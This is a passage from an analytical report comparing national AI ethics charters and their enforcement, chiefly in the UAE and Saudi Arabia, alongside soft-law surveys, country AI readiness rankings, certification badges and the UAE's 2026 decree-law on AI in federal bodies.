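The UAE charter includes national ambition among its ethical principles. The eighth of the twelve, "Technological Excellence", sets out the country's wish for "global leadership" to "enhance competitiveness", and the introduction sets the goal of making the UAE a leading nation in AI by 2031. Nobody could breach such a principle, and it leaves open what should happen when excellence and safety conflict, for example when a hospital wants to be the first to install a diagnostic system untested on local patients.

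The charter does not mention investment, but the UAE Government's web page about it lists "Enhance innovation and attract investments" among the expected outcomes, along with an improved ranking in global indices. This is the clearest evidence for any of the nine texts that a government expected its charter to bring in capital, since other governments name investment as a goal of their AI policy in general. Zawya, a business news site, carried the launch announcement, in which the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, spoke of making the UAE a "global leader in AI" and of raising public trust.

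Building public trust in AI can also help attract investment, since people will not buy AI services they distrust. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, makes this argument openly. Its *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* cites a survey in which only 35 percent of consumers worldwide trusted how organisations were using AI, and concludes that companies must do more to use it responsibly. It also describes Singapore as a "heavy weight" in AI governance.

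The EU's forty-page guidelines, which include a checklist, contain much the same boast as the UAE's five-page text, which imposes no duties. The EU's expert group hoped its approach would make Europe a "global leader in cutting-edge AI", and argued that trustworthy products would give the continent "responsible competitiveness". Daly and colleagues noted in 2019 that the EU was "positioning itself as a frontrunner" in the debate on AI ethics.

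China's 2019 principles contain no claim to leadership, although the country's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The committee had no need to repeat that goal in an ethics text, so the absence of national ambition from a charter does not show that the government lacks it.

The English version of the same principles, published under the name of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence as *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), suggests some attention to foreign readers. Its preamble refers to the United Nations' sustainable development goals, while DigiChina's has "economically, socially, and ecologically sustainable development". On bias, it adds "as much as possible" to DigiChina's "eliminate bias and discrimination". These differences may only reflect a translator's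 habits. The state newspaper China Daily also published the principles, as *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, on its Invest in China website, apparently because an editor thought investors might want them.

Bahrain used a shared regional guide to distinguish itself from its neighbours. The iGA presented its policy and the GCC guide as "reinforcing Bahrain's regional artificial intelligence leadership". The Daily Tribune's *Ethical AI Gets Bahrain Boost* called the country the first in the region to combine local law and cultural identity in this way. The guide belongs equally to the other five GCC members, so adopting it can set Bahrain apart only until they adopt it too.

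### Where governments launched them

Singapore launched its 2019, 2020 and 2026 AI frameworks at Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting, along with a testing toolkit in 2022. The exception is its framework for generative AI. Singapore published a draft for international comment in January 2024 and released the final version that May at a technology conference in Singapore.

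Davos gave Singapore an audience of executives and ministers it wanted to impress. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore positions itself as early mover on agentic AI governance at Davos*, reported that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, hoped to influence how companies design agents before their designs settle. That is a reason, apart from reputation, to launch early and in front of those companies. One of the World Economic Forum's centres had also helped Singapore write the self-assessment guide published with the 2020 edition.

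The Future of Privacy Forum sees a more modest role for Singapore, which it considers so small that it is likely to be a "price-taker", meaning that it must adapt to AI rules that larger powers set. A government in that position would want its framework to be compatible with those of other countries, and Davos is a good place to show foreign companies that it is.

Saudi Arabia's case shows why the setting of a launch proves little by itself. SDAIA opened its draft to public consultation in September 2022, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022) reported it during the Global AI Summit in Riyadh. The summit is a sign of branding, but the draft also went through consultation, which is a sign of a serious rule.

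### The same principle, different duties

Most of these texts endorse human oversight or something close to it, but the phrase is too vague to settle, for example, whether a bank may use software to refuse small loans when no employee looks at the refusals.

The UAE charter emphasises "the irreplaceable value of human judgment" and correcting errors. It doesn't specify who should correct them or when, so the bank could not tell whether it needed a reviewer.

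SDAIA is more exact. It requires a person to supervise systems that make irreversible decisions or decisions about preserving life, and a small loan probably involves neither. The bank would not have to check each refusal, but it would still have to let authorised staff monitor the system and step in, and set up a way to record and resolve complaints.

In Singapore, the bank would rate how likely the software is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. It would then choose whether a person approves each decision, watches and intervenes when necessary, or stays out entirely. If it rated the harm as slight, it could leave people out and still follow the framework. The version for AI agents is stricter and requires a person to approve actions at "significant checkpoints". The ministry's reason for caution is that people tend to over-trust an automated system that has been reliable in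 the past.

The EU's guidelines also describe several degrees of human control, and call for more testing and stricter governance when a system has less oversight. The bank could automate its refusals, but it would have to test the system more thoroughly beforehand.

China's 2019 principles have no separate principle on human oversight. They require AI to be "controllable" without saying whether the user, the company or the state should control it. The Ethical Norms of 2021 partly answer this by giving people the right to decline an AI service, to leave it, and to stop the system. These rights don't oblige anyone to supervise the system, and the right to leave does little for a customer who has already been denied a loan.

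A researcher counting the charters that endorse human control would probably score all of these texts the same, except perhaps the first Chinese one.

The charters differ more in what they mean by "society". China's 2019 text makes AI development conditional on "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights", in DigiChina's translation. The official English version has "social security", which readers may take to mean pensions. The Chinese phrase, *shehui anquan*, refers to public safety and, in official use, to public order as well. The principles do not specify which condition prevails if the two conflict. For example, software that identifies people at a protest might serve public order but violate their rights.

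The Gulf texts tie AI to community values. Saudi designers must build models on human rights and the Kingdom's cultural values, and SDAIA expects them to check regularly that results conflict with neither. The GCC guide adds Islamic principles and national identity. Again, the texts do not rank these commitments, so a developer of a chatbot that answers questions about religion or sexuality would have to guess which one takes priority.

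The EU experts' concerns about society included AI's effect on elections and democratic debate. They feared, in part, that governments or companies would manipulate citizens. SDAIA shares some of that concern, since it forbids social scoring. Its text also says AI "should not" be used for mass surveillance, but that is softer wording than a ban, and surveillance is missing from its list of forbidden uses. The omission matters because the state would be the most likely user of mass surveillance in Saudi Arabia.

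Inclusion, too, can mean different policies. In the UAE it means access to technology for everyone. The Chinese principle on inclusion also covers narrowing the gap between regions and preventing monopolies over data and platforms, which other countries would treat as matters of economic policy and competition law.

### What drafters leave out of a text

You can seldom tell from a published charter's wording what its drafters gave up in negotiation. The EU's guidelines are unusual because one of the negotiators described the process in public. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher on the expert group, wrote in April 2019 that he had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Many members, including those from industry, insisted on dropping the phrase, and the final text uses "critical concerns" instead. Someone who read only the guidelines would not learn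 that some drafters had wanted bans. There is no comparable account of how officials wrote the UAE charter, so outsiders can't tell whether they considered a duty and dropped it or never thought of one.

Copied wording is also hard to interpret. Baker McKenzie's list of who the Saudi principles apply to, from people "designing, developing, deploying" AI systems to "workers, and consumers", follows the EU guidelines almost word for word. Drafters may copy a respected text to look respectable, as Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations would predict. They may also copy it because it is good, or because companies that already follow the European text will find a similar charter easier to apply.

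The charters contain no penalties, but some breaches of them would also break a law. The last of the UAE's twelve principles concerns obedience to existing laws and treaties. SDAIA repeatedly refers developers to the Saudi law on personal data, and Bahrain's policy refers them to Bahrain's data law. For harms that no existing law covers, such as bias in a hiring tool where that kind of discrimination is legal, the charter may be the only text a victim could cite.

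## Surveys of AI ethics documents and country rankings

None of the nine charters in the table above sets a penalty, but nine are too few to show whether that is typical. Since 2019, researchers have counted hundreds of AI ethics documents and checked how often any action followed. Several organisations also rank countries partly on whether they have published such a document, which gives governments a reason to write one even if they don't plan to apply it.

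### The database of 634 programmes

In 2021, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University published the largest count of AI soft law programmes. Their paper, *Soft law 2.0*, counts programmes that fit the definition of soft law, deal with the governance or management of AI, and appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634 through a scoping review, which is a broad search meant to map what exists on a subject. They coded each programme on 14 variables and labelled its text with 15 themes and 78 narrower sub-themes.

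Most programmes in the database were little more than text, with 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles but only 16 certificates or similar voluntary schemes. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, the two researchers' summary for the American think tank Brookings, reports that about 90 percent of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019 and that public bodies had created 36 percent.

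About 30 percent of the 634 programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Marchant wrote in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that about two thirds had no public mechanism for making sure they would keep their promises. Either figure leaves more than 400 programmes without one.

The test was also generous, since a national charter could have passed by promising to train officials. Staff training, a budget, a committee, a responsible executive and checks by outsiders all counted as mechanisms. Most of these help implement a document's principles, and only the outside checks come close to enforcing them.

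The finding has other limits. In a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA*, Gutierrez said that the search had focused on programmes in English, with Google Translate used for others it turned up. The two-thirds figure covers company codes and professional standards as well as government texts, so it is not a rate for national charters. The researchers also coded only what programmes mentioned, so they may have missed mechanisms that some ministries never publicised and credited others with committees that were announced but never met.

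The Charles Koch Foundation, an American funder of free-market causes, paid for the Arizona State project behind the journal issue on AI soft law by Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021). That might make a reader suspicious of praise for voluntary rules, but less so of criticism. Marchant thinks soft law is useful, so he had little reason to exaggerate how much of it lacks any follow-through.

Marchant argued that soft law is more effective when it has credible indirect enforcement and is perceived as legitimate. His example is stem cell research, where leading journals publish only work that follows agreed standards. Scientists who ignore the standards break no law, but they lose the publications their careers depend on. A government could do something similar by refusing public contracts to companies that ignore its charter.

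He drew the two features from past and present successes. The project's own case studies of earlier technologies, such as nanotechnology, had found a mixed record. The database cannot confirm that the two features lead to success, because it records the features of programmes but not what anyone did differently afterwards.

Gutierrez also described three incentives that lead organisations to follow soft law. They may expect a binding law if they ignore it, hope to prevent such a law, or benefit directly, for example through a better reputation. Usually only reputation motivates a government to follow its own national charter, since no higher authority can threaten it with a law.

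### Counts from 2024 to 2026

The database stops before generative AI, the EU's AI Act and most of the charters compared above, so it covers only the first wave. Its creators predicted in 2021 that soft law would stay the dominant form of AI governance "for the foreseeable future". *Regulatory Markets* (2023) quotes this forecast in looking back on what it calls the era of "AI ethics".

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) argues that governments moved from soft to binding law after generative AI spread at the end of 2022. That move looks less secure in the five texts it analyses, because only the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI were in force. President Trump had already revoked the American executive order, and the Canadian and Brazilian texts were bills that had not become law.

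Soft law instruments still outnumber binding ones. Appaya and Ng (2024) put the number of countries with AI policies or initiatives at over 70 in the World Bank report *Global Trends in AI Governance*. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), national strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. The low share of binding provisions that Schwab and colleagues found for general-purpose AI is also consistent with the dominance of soft law. The prediction and the claim of a shift can both be true, because a few large jurisdictions have passed laws while many others have published their first strategies.

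### Principles without practice

In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Montreal researchers Tidjon and Khomh (2022) made an early attempt to measure how AI ethics principles were being implemented. They looked at more than 350 reports and websites and kept 100, which yielded 100 sets of principles from 29 countries and 121 implementations from only 14.

The survey used the word "implementation" loosely. Only 20 of the 121 items it counted were laws or regulations, while 28 were software and 26 were guidelines, which many readers would count as more principles. The gaps it identified, a lack of effective tools and of practical training courses, are weak evidence about compliance.

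The sample is also not good evidence about governments. It mixes ministries' texts with those of universities and companies. South Africa's principles, for example, came from a research institute. The list of 29 countries includes Amsterdam as well as the Netherlands. A country shown with no implementation may have some that the 100 documents don't cover.

The Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition appeared in July 2026, is much more systematic. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the centre, a South African think tank, hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025, which produced more than 68,000 data points. This edition distinguishes more strongly between having a framework (a law, policy, strategy or guideline)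 and putting it into practice.

Where a country had a framework on a topic, the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases, and in 45 percent in the Global South (mostly poorer countries). Of 215 recent AI-related frameworks, 164 were non-binding. In the Global South, 78 percent of frameworks were non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North. The average score was roughly 35 out of 100.

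In Africa, governments had implemented 66 percent of frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20 percent of those on ethics and sustainability. One likely reason is that a rule on bias requires someone to change a product, so it meets more resistance than a training course. Only 18 percent of the 135 countries require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. This was the weakest indicator in the index, even though outsiders could check this kind of promise most easily.

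The 55 percent figure overstates enforcement, because budgets, programmes and consultations all count as implementation. It may also understate activity in secretive states, where even real work would leave little evidence for a local expert to find.

These counts do not show why enforcement is missing or how much publicity governments sought, so they cannot test the branding explanation. Some evidence points to a lack of capacity. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) reports that high-income countries lead middle-income ones by over 40 percentage points in their ability to implement regulation. A lack of capacity cannot fully explain missing enforcement in rich states such as the UAE, although the same article notes that oversight bodies often lag behind innovation agencies in advanced economies too.

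### How a published document raises a rank

The best-known ranking of governments on AI is the Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. In earlier editions, the consultancy averaged scores for three pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2024) states that a government "should have a strategic vision" for AI. *Data Critique*, an analysis on a UCLA website, explains that the pillars had equal weight, as did the dimensions within each pillar, and that scores for the Vision dimension came from two online collections of government AI policies.

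The Vision dimension recorded whether a country had a national AI strategy. It was one of four dimensions in one of three pillars, so moving from no strategy to a published one added 8.3 points out of 100 (100 × 1/4 × 1/3).

Israel came last of twenty leading countries in the 2021 scores that Tidjon and Khomh reprint. Its technology sector had the seventh-best score, but its government had the worst, and the country did not publish its first national AI strategy until April 2025. The table shows how a strategy could have changed Israel's 2021 result, assuming that Israel received no credit for Vision.

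| Credit for a strategy | Israel's total score | Place among the twenty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 20th |
| Half, for a strategy in preparation | 74.2 | 16th |
| Full, for a published strategy | 78.3 | 6th |

Israel could have overtaken Germany, Canada and Japan without a single company or ministry doing anything new with AI.

An ethics charter added much less to a country's score than a strategy did. It counted toward a different dimension, Governance and Ethics, which also covered matters such as cybersecurity. If the charter was one of five indicators in that dimension, it alone would have added about 1.7 points.

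Oxford Insights has since rebuilt the index. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) describe the 2025 edition, which scores 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars. Countries still get credit for documents under two of the pillars. Policy Capacity covers whether a country has a clear national vision, and Governance covers whether the government promotes clear principles. Both also cover more than documents, such as resources for the vision and good practice within the public sector. Iida, Rahim and colleagues accept that some governments will use soft law where others legislate, so a country can score well without passing an AI law.

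Egypt scored a perfect 100 for Policy Capacity, as did the United Kingdom and Australia, but ranked 51st overall with 57.5 points, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. If the six pillars count equally, Egypt averaged 49 on the other five, so its policy score raised its total by 8.5 points. The Philippines scored 84.5 for policy capacity but 48.11 for infrastructure and 42.46 for the spread of AI through the economy, according to Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026). Türkiye ranked 53rd, even though Iida and colleagues remark that it has not fulfilled commitments from its national strategy of several years ago.

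CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* concludes that high-scoring countries tend to have AI strategies and ethical frameworks. This is partly circular, because having them helps raise a country's score.

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) lists the Global AI Index, by the British news company Tortoise Media, as one of the few that cover both the development of AI and its governance. The 2024 edition scored 83 countries on 122 indicators in seven groups, one of which, Government Strategy, covers national strategies and promises of public money. Saudi Arabia came first in that group in 2023 but well outside the top twenty overall, so a country could lead on plans and budgets without raising its overall score much.

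A country's rank depends heavily on what an index counts. Nigeria came 38th of 135 in the Global Index on Responsible AI, the best in Africa, but 70th in the 2025 readiness index. *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* (Whitehead, 2026) adds in its headline that leading on governance is not the same as deploying AI. Singapore came second in the 2021 readiness index but scored slightly below Nigeria on the responsible AI index, which gives more weight to laws and evidence of implementation.

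### How governments advertise their ranks

The UAE's web page on its charter lists a higher ranking in global indices among the charter's expected results. Other governments publicize rankings they already hold. In December 2025 the Saudi state news agency announced that the kingdom ranked first in the Middle East and North Africa in Oxford Insights' readiness index, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) presented this as a sign of "rapid progress". Oxford Insights replaced that version a month later, but Saudi Arabia still ranked first in the region and 15th worldwide, with the UAE 19th.

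Newspapers can also turn a report into a ranking. In August 2026 the Dubai newspaper Gulf News presented a World Bank report as placing the UAE among the world's AI leaders. According to Ata's *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, the evidence was the country's Falcon models, its inflow of skilled workers and its heavy use of ChatGPT. None of this evidence is about how the state governs AI.

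刘 (2026) reported in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* that a Chinese index, compiled by a state institute with Peking University, placed China second of 46 countries. The result was released at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The index put the United States 18 points ahead of China, so its compilers were not simply flattering their government. Oxford Insights placed China eighth but thought its ranking probably understated what China can do.

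Governments may advertise their ranks because outsiders use them as advice on where to invest. Tidjon and Khomh, for example, concluded from the readiness scores that the United States, Britain and Germany were more favourable places for AI investment. The index does not measure what investors earn or how courts treat them.

The fact that a government advertises its rank does not prove that it wrote its strategy to improve that rank. The evidence that governments change policy to raise their rank is much stronger for an older index.

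### The precedent of Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report scored countries each year on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company, and from 2005 the Bank combined the scores into one ranking. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), the political scientists Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that governments responded to the ranking with reforms that improved their place in it. They also tested how the ranking affected professional investors' opinions of countries.

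The case study was India, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi made a place in the top 50 of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking a national goal. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The study shows that a ranking can change what governments do, but not that business became easier for most Indian firms. The Bank assessed only the rules in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms there could raise India's rank without helping firms in states such as Bihar.

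Writing an AI strategy takes far less effort than passing a new insolvency law, so governments might try to climb AI rankings more readily than the World Bank's business rankings. But no AI index has the World Bank's authority, and a finance minister may not care about their country's place in one.

In August 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business report because of irregularities in the data. That December, after a review, it concluded that staff had altered figures for four countries in ways that did not follow the report's method.

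| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| UAE | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

Most of the corrections to the World Bank's Doing Business rankings were small, and Azerbaijan's true rank was better than the published one, but the circumstances behind the errors were more damaging. WilmerHale, a law firm that the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior leaders, at a time when the Bank wanted its members' support for a capital increase. It also reported that changes to Saudi Arabia's data had put the kingdom ahead of Jordan on the list of most improved countries. The Bank ended Doing Business that month. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when China's data was changed, denied wrongdoing, and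 the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, kept her in her post.

The pressure that WilmerHale described came from inside the Bank, which depended on the governments it ranked for capital and sold some of them advice on reform. Oxford Insights has a similar but smaller conflict of interest, since its chief executive writes in the 2025 index of supporting many governments in their work on AI. Nobody has reported an altered score in its index. Having a strategy could add as much as 8.3 points to a government's score in the earlier editions, which made it an easier way to rise than pressuring the compilers.

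## What followed the charters in the Gulf states

The governments of the UAE and Saudi Arabia advertise their places in AI rankings, and both have published ethics texts that set no penalties. Since 2019 they have also created self-assessment tools, certificates and public bodies, and in December 2026 the UAE issued a law on how its federal bodies may use AI. Private companies can still ignore most of these measures without breaking a law.

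### The UAE before its decree-law

Dubai published ethical principles for AI in January 2019, five years before the federal government issued its charter. Smart Dubai, the office that then ran the emirate's digital services, released them with an online tool that developers used to rate their own systems against the principles. A company with a poor result did not have to report it or change anything.

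In 2025 Dubai added the Dubai AI Seal, a certificate for companies that sell AI services. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI Seal Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI* presents the seal as a commitment to "secure, ethical" AI, and 325 companies had applied by that May. The seal has more force than the self-assessment tool because Dubai told its government bodies to buy AI services from companies that hold it. A company without the seal breaks no law but may lose government contracts. Marchant recommended this kind of indirect enforcement for soft law. How well it works depends on how many applicants fail, and the number of applications does not show that.

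In June 2026 the UAE's federal government created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. It reports directly to the Cabinet and is headed by Omar Al Olama, the AI minister who launched the charter (Ata, 2026, *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*). It took over the government's AI office, part of the telecommunications regulator, and the Emirates Data Office, the regulator for the country's data protection law.

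The new authority drafts AI legislation and must also increase AI's contribution to the economy. If an AI company misused its customers' data, the same body would have to investigate the company and help the industry grow. The authority's role in drafting laws suggests that the government wanted more than publicity, but it would probably have kept its data regulator separate if it were planning strict inspections.

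### What the decree-law of December 2026 requires

The UAE's decree-law on AI in federal bodies both permits and limits the use of AI. Many statutes assign a decision to a particular ministry or official, which leaves it unclear whether software may take part. The decree-law allows federal bodies to use AI in their work and decisions without amending each of those statutes. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, notes that on 25 November the Cabinet had reviewed plans for Mira, an AI assistant that all users of federal services should be able to use from March 2027. Regardless of its views on ethics, a government needs a legal basis for such plans.

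On 8 December 2026, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan gave the fullest account of the conditions. Before and during use, a federal body must assess and classify a system's risks and check that the system suits the task. AI may analyse a case and recommend an outcome, but it may not exercise discretion in the authority's place. For example, software could presumably renew a permit when the only requirements are a paid fee and a valid document, but an official would have to decide whether an applicant was of good character.

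Human oversight must be proportionate to the use, its risk and the system's autonomy. The law allows several forms of oversight, so an official need not review every decision unless another statute forbids automating it. When AI substantially helps prepare a decision that has legal effects on a particular person, the federal body must tell that person, subject to secrecy and security limits. People keep their existing rights of appeal, but the reports mention no new ones.

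One exemption could exclude many systems from the law. According to Al Bayan, the law does not cover tools that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions, as long as they cannot choose or carry out a course of action themselves. A program that flags a family's housing claim as suspicious but leaves a clerk to stop the payment seems to fall outside the law, and the family might never learn that software was involved, even if the clerk follows its advice every time.

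The law does not apply to private companies' own use of AI, or to use in the free zones, which are business districts with some rules of their own. It does cover companies that perform government tasks, such as processing visa applications for a ministry. The Cabinet may also regulate AI in professions that federal bodies supervise, which could eventually affect private practitioners.

The Cabinet has yet to issue the regulations that will set the general requirements and assign responsibility for supervision. It can also write special rules for a particular body if the head of that body requests them, so a ministry that found the general rules inconvenient could ask for different ones.

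The UAE's 2021 data protection law is a discouraging precedent. It came into force in January 2022 but left the detailed regulations and fines to later Cabinet decisions, and by mid-2025 the Cabinet had issued neither. If the AI regulations take as long, federal bodies will be allowed to use AI for years before they have detailed rules on how to use it.

Neither Al Bayan nor Al Amir mentions a penalty or an outside inspector. Fining a ministry would achieve little, since the money would move from one part of the state to another. It matters more whether a court will cancel a decision that software made unlawfully. The existing appeal rights might allow this, but people can use them only if they know software made the decision.

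The link between the charter and the law is weak. They share only widely used terms such as transparency, and neither newspaper account mentions the charter. The need to run services with AI explains the law's timing at least as well as the charter does.

The UAE imposes binding rules on private users of AI when it considers the subject important enough. In September 2025, its media regulator banned the use of AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval, and warned of fines. The rule protects the state's image, and the government made it without waiting for the technology to stabilize.

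### The Saudi badges

SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority, proposed ethics badges in the 2023 version of its principles to motivate organisations to comply. That version also added an optional register of organisations but no sanctions, although, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the principles describe SDAIA as the regulatory, supervisory and enforcement authority.

The programme began in January 2025. According to Zawya, companies apply through SDAIA's National Data Governance Platform, which has tools for assessing their products and services. They can earn one of five badges: conscious, adoptive, committed, reliable or pioneer. The badge comes with an accreditation certificate valid for one year.

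Much of the assessment seems to depend on what companies report about themselves. According to a summary by GCC BDI, a business group, the principles make organisations mainly responsible for their own compliance and require them to appoint an internal Responsible AI Officer and AI System Assessor. Zawya's account mentions no site visits or tests by outsiders. SDAIA does use outside experts elsewhere. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Opens Registration for AI Professional Badges* (2026) reports that an independent scientific committee supervises its exams for engineers and data scientists.

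SDAIA awarded the first 40 certificates less than a week after announcing the programme. Middle East AI News' *SDAIA certifies 40 AI Service Providers in Saudi Arabia* interpreted the speed as a sign that the certificate had become a priority, and added that accreditation "is not a complicated process". A week is too short to examine 40 companies' systems in any depth, but some of the work may have been done earlier. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA's National Data Management Office Director Awards AI Service Provider Accreditation Certificates* mentions early adopters of the badges at the award ceremony, and SDAIA already had a self-assessment tool by December 2024.

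By December 2025 SDAIA had granted more than 50 certificates, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th globally, first in Arab world* (2025). It had issued 40 of them at the opening event, so it apparently added only ten or so in the next eleven months. The first certificates would have expired around January 2026, and the total does not show how many companies renewed theirs or still hold one.

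Neither the news reports on the awards nor SDAIA's announcement mentions any badge that SDAIA refused or withdrew. Refusals may be rare because a weak applicant can receive the lowest badge instead. In Spence's terms, customers learn little from a badge that almost anyone can earn, and only its level could help them distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Middle East AI News named five certified companies, including Elm and SCAI, but did not give their levels.

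Elm and SCAI also have an awkward connection to SDAIA, which certified them. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both SDAIA's board and the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi state's main investment fund, which was the majority owner of Elm and the owner of SCAI. The culture ministry also received an AI Ethics Medal at SDAIA's 2024 AI summit (Ajel News' *GAIN Summit Honours Culture Ministry with AI Ethics Medal* (2024)). State bodies and state companies may well deserve such awards, but outsiders have no way to check.

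The badges' use in publicity is much better documented. According to Riyadh Daily, they are meant to make the kingdom a leader in the responsible use of AI. An article in the Spanish newspaper El Independiente (2024), written like a press release, said the self-assessment tool would "encourage investment". Saudi Gazette listed the badges among the programmes that had strengthened the country's place in the Global AI Index.

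In 2026 the badge programme was one of nine SDAIA projects nominated for the World Summit on the Information Society Prizes. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, runs the prizes. Leaders MENA's *Nine SDAIA Projects Nominated for WSIS Prizes 2026* included a voting link, and another Saudi regulator also asked the public to vote for the country's projects. SceneNow's *Nine Saudi Data & AI Projects Up for 2026 Information Society Prizes* (2026) called the list an "international shortlist". A place on it shows that a project attracted attention, but a public vote does not test whether a badge makes AI systems fairer.

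SDAIA publishes figures on certificates, people trained and officials attending, but the reports include no figures on systems that companies corrected or withdrew. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling predicts.

### Saudi risk rules and the drafts of 2026

Saudi Arabia declared 2026 its "Year of Artificial Intelligence", and the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) then issued much more detailed documents. One, the National AI Risk Management Framework, is guidance for all government and private organisations. The law firm Gowling WLG dates it to April 2026, while the advisory firm DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) gives 14 July. During an earlier consultation, the US government's International Trade Administration had encouraged American companies to help shape Saudi rules by commenting on a draft.

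Gowling WLG describes five phases that an organisation repeats throughout a system's life: defining what the system is for and who will use it, listing the risks, scoring them, deciding how to treat them, and monitoring the results. The organisation rates each harm's yearly likelihood from 1 (under 1 percent) to 4 (at least 50 percent) and its impact from 1 (low) to 4 (catastrophic), then multiplies the two to get a score from 1 to 16. The table applies this method to five invented cases.

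| Yearly chance of the harm | Impact | Score | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | Low | 4 × 1 = 4 | Medium |
| Under 1% | Catastrophic | 1 × 4 = 4 | Medium |
| 1–10% | Catastrophic | 2 × 4 = 8 | High |
| 10–50% | Catastrophic | 3 × 4 = 12 | High |
| At least 50% | Catastrophic | 4 × 4 = 16 | Catastrophic |

A chatbot that is almost certain to annoy some users scores the same as a system with a small chance of exposing a whole population's medical records. A system with a 40 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe is rated only "high" risk. Many organisations use grids like this because they are easy to explain, but the scores hide large differences in expected harm.

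An organisation may also accept a risk that remains within "agreed limits", which it largely sets itself because the framework has no performance benchmarks. An appendix gives the example of a government agency that uses a language model to draft internal reports, and lists eight risks, all rated medium. The example would help a manager who has never assessed AI before, and it shows that SDAIA has put more work into practical guidance than it would need to if the government wanted only slogans.

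The most important draft is the Responsible AI Policy, on which SDAIA consulted the public from April to June 2026. According to DGA Group, it would set obligations for developers, users and publishers of AI systems in government, business and the non-profit sector. It would also introduce risk tiers, system registration, ethics labels and audits. If SDAIA adopts these duties and can enforce them, Saudi Arabia will move from voluntary badges to binding rules for companies.

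Other drafts that summer had different aims. The AI-First Policy would make AI the default consideration for public services. The national cybersecurity agency proposed voluntary AI security guidelines. SDAIA consulted on standards for licensing firms that audit compliance with the data protection law.

DGA Group expects binding rules to eventually follow the voluntary ones, and Gowling WLG thinks the risk framework will probably influence future enforcement. Both firms sell advice to companies that would have to comply, so they benefit if clients believe this. The prediction is still reasonable, because the draft policy's registration and audit duties would be hard to administer without some legal force.

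The 2021 version of Saudi Arabia's data protection law strictly limited sending personal data abroad and set a prison term for violations. International companies objected, and the government postponed the law. Amendments in 2023 relaxed the limits and removed that prison term. The most direct evidence for the enforcement claim would be a government softening a penalty after investors complained, and this case comes close. But the law still carries fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), and it became fully enforceable in September 2024.

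### Data protection and the free zones

Data protection laws give Gulf regulators their clearest powers over AI companies, because most AI systems that make decisions about people use personal data. A company that trains a model on customer records without a legal basis can break such a law regardless of any ethics charter.

The UAE's federal data protection law gives people the right to object to some automated decisions, but it excludes government data, government bodies that handle personal data, and companies in free zones that have their own data laws. One of these zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), has the country's most specific binding rule on AI, Regulation 10, which it added to its data protection rules in September 2023. Companies that use autonomous systems to process personal data must tell people about it and design those systems to be fair, transparent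 and accountable. High-risk uses have extra requirements, such as certification and appointing a responsible officer.

The DIFC rule is better explained by demand for data protection than by simple branding. Banks' clients want to know that their data is safe, and the zone wants European regulators to trust its protection. The zone exists to attract foreign banks and technology companies, and a government trying to attract them with light rules would have left them alone. The rule also preceded the national charter by ten months.

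Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, ADGM, has its own data protection regulations, with fines of up to $28 million. Gulf regulators rarely name the companies they penalise, so outsiders cannot easily judge how often these regulators impose such fines or whether any case involved AI.

Saudi Arabia is building an inspection system around its data law. Rules that took effect on 17 February 2026 set out how organisations can get certified as compliant, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Draft standards for private auditors would add outside checks, which the ethics badges seem to lack. The data law matters far more than the badges to a company deciding where to spend its compliance budget.

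### Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman

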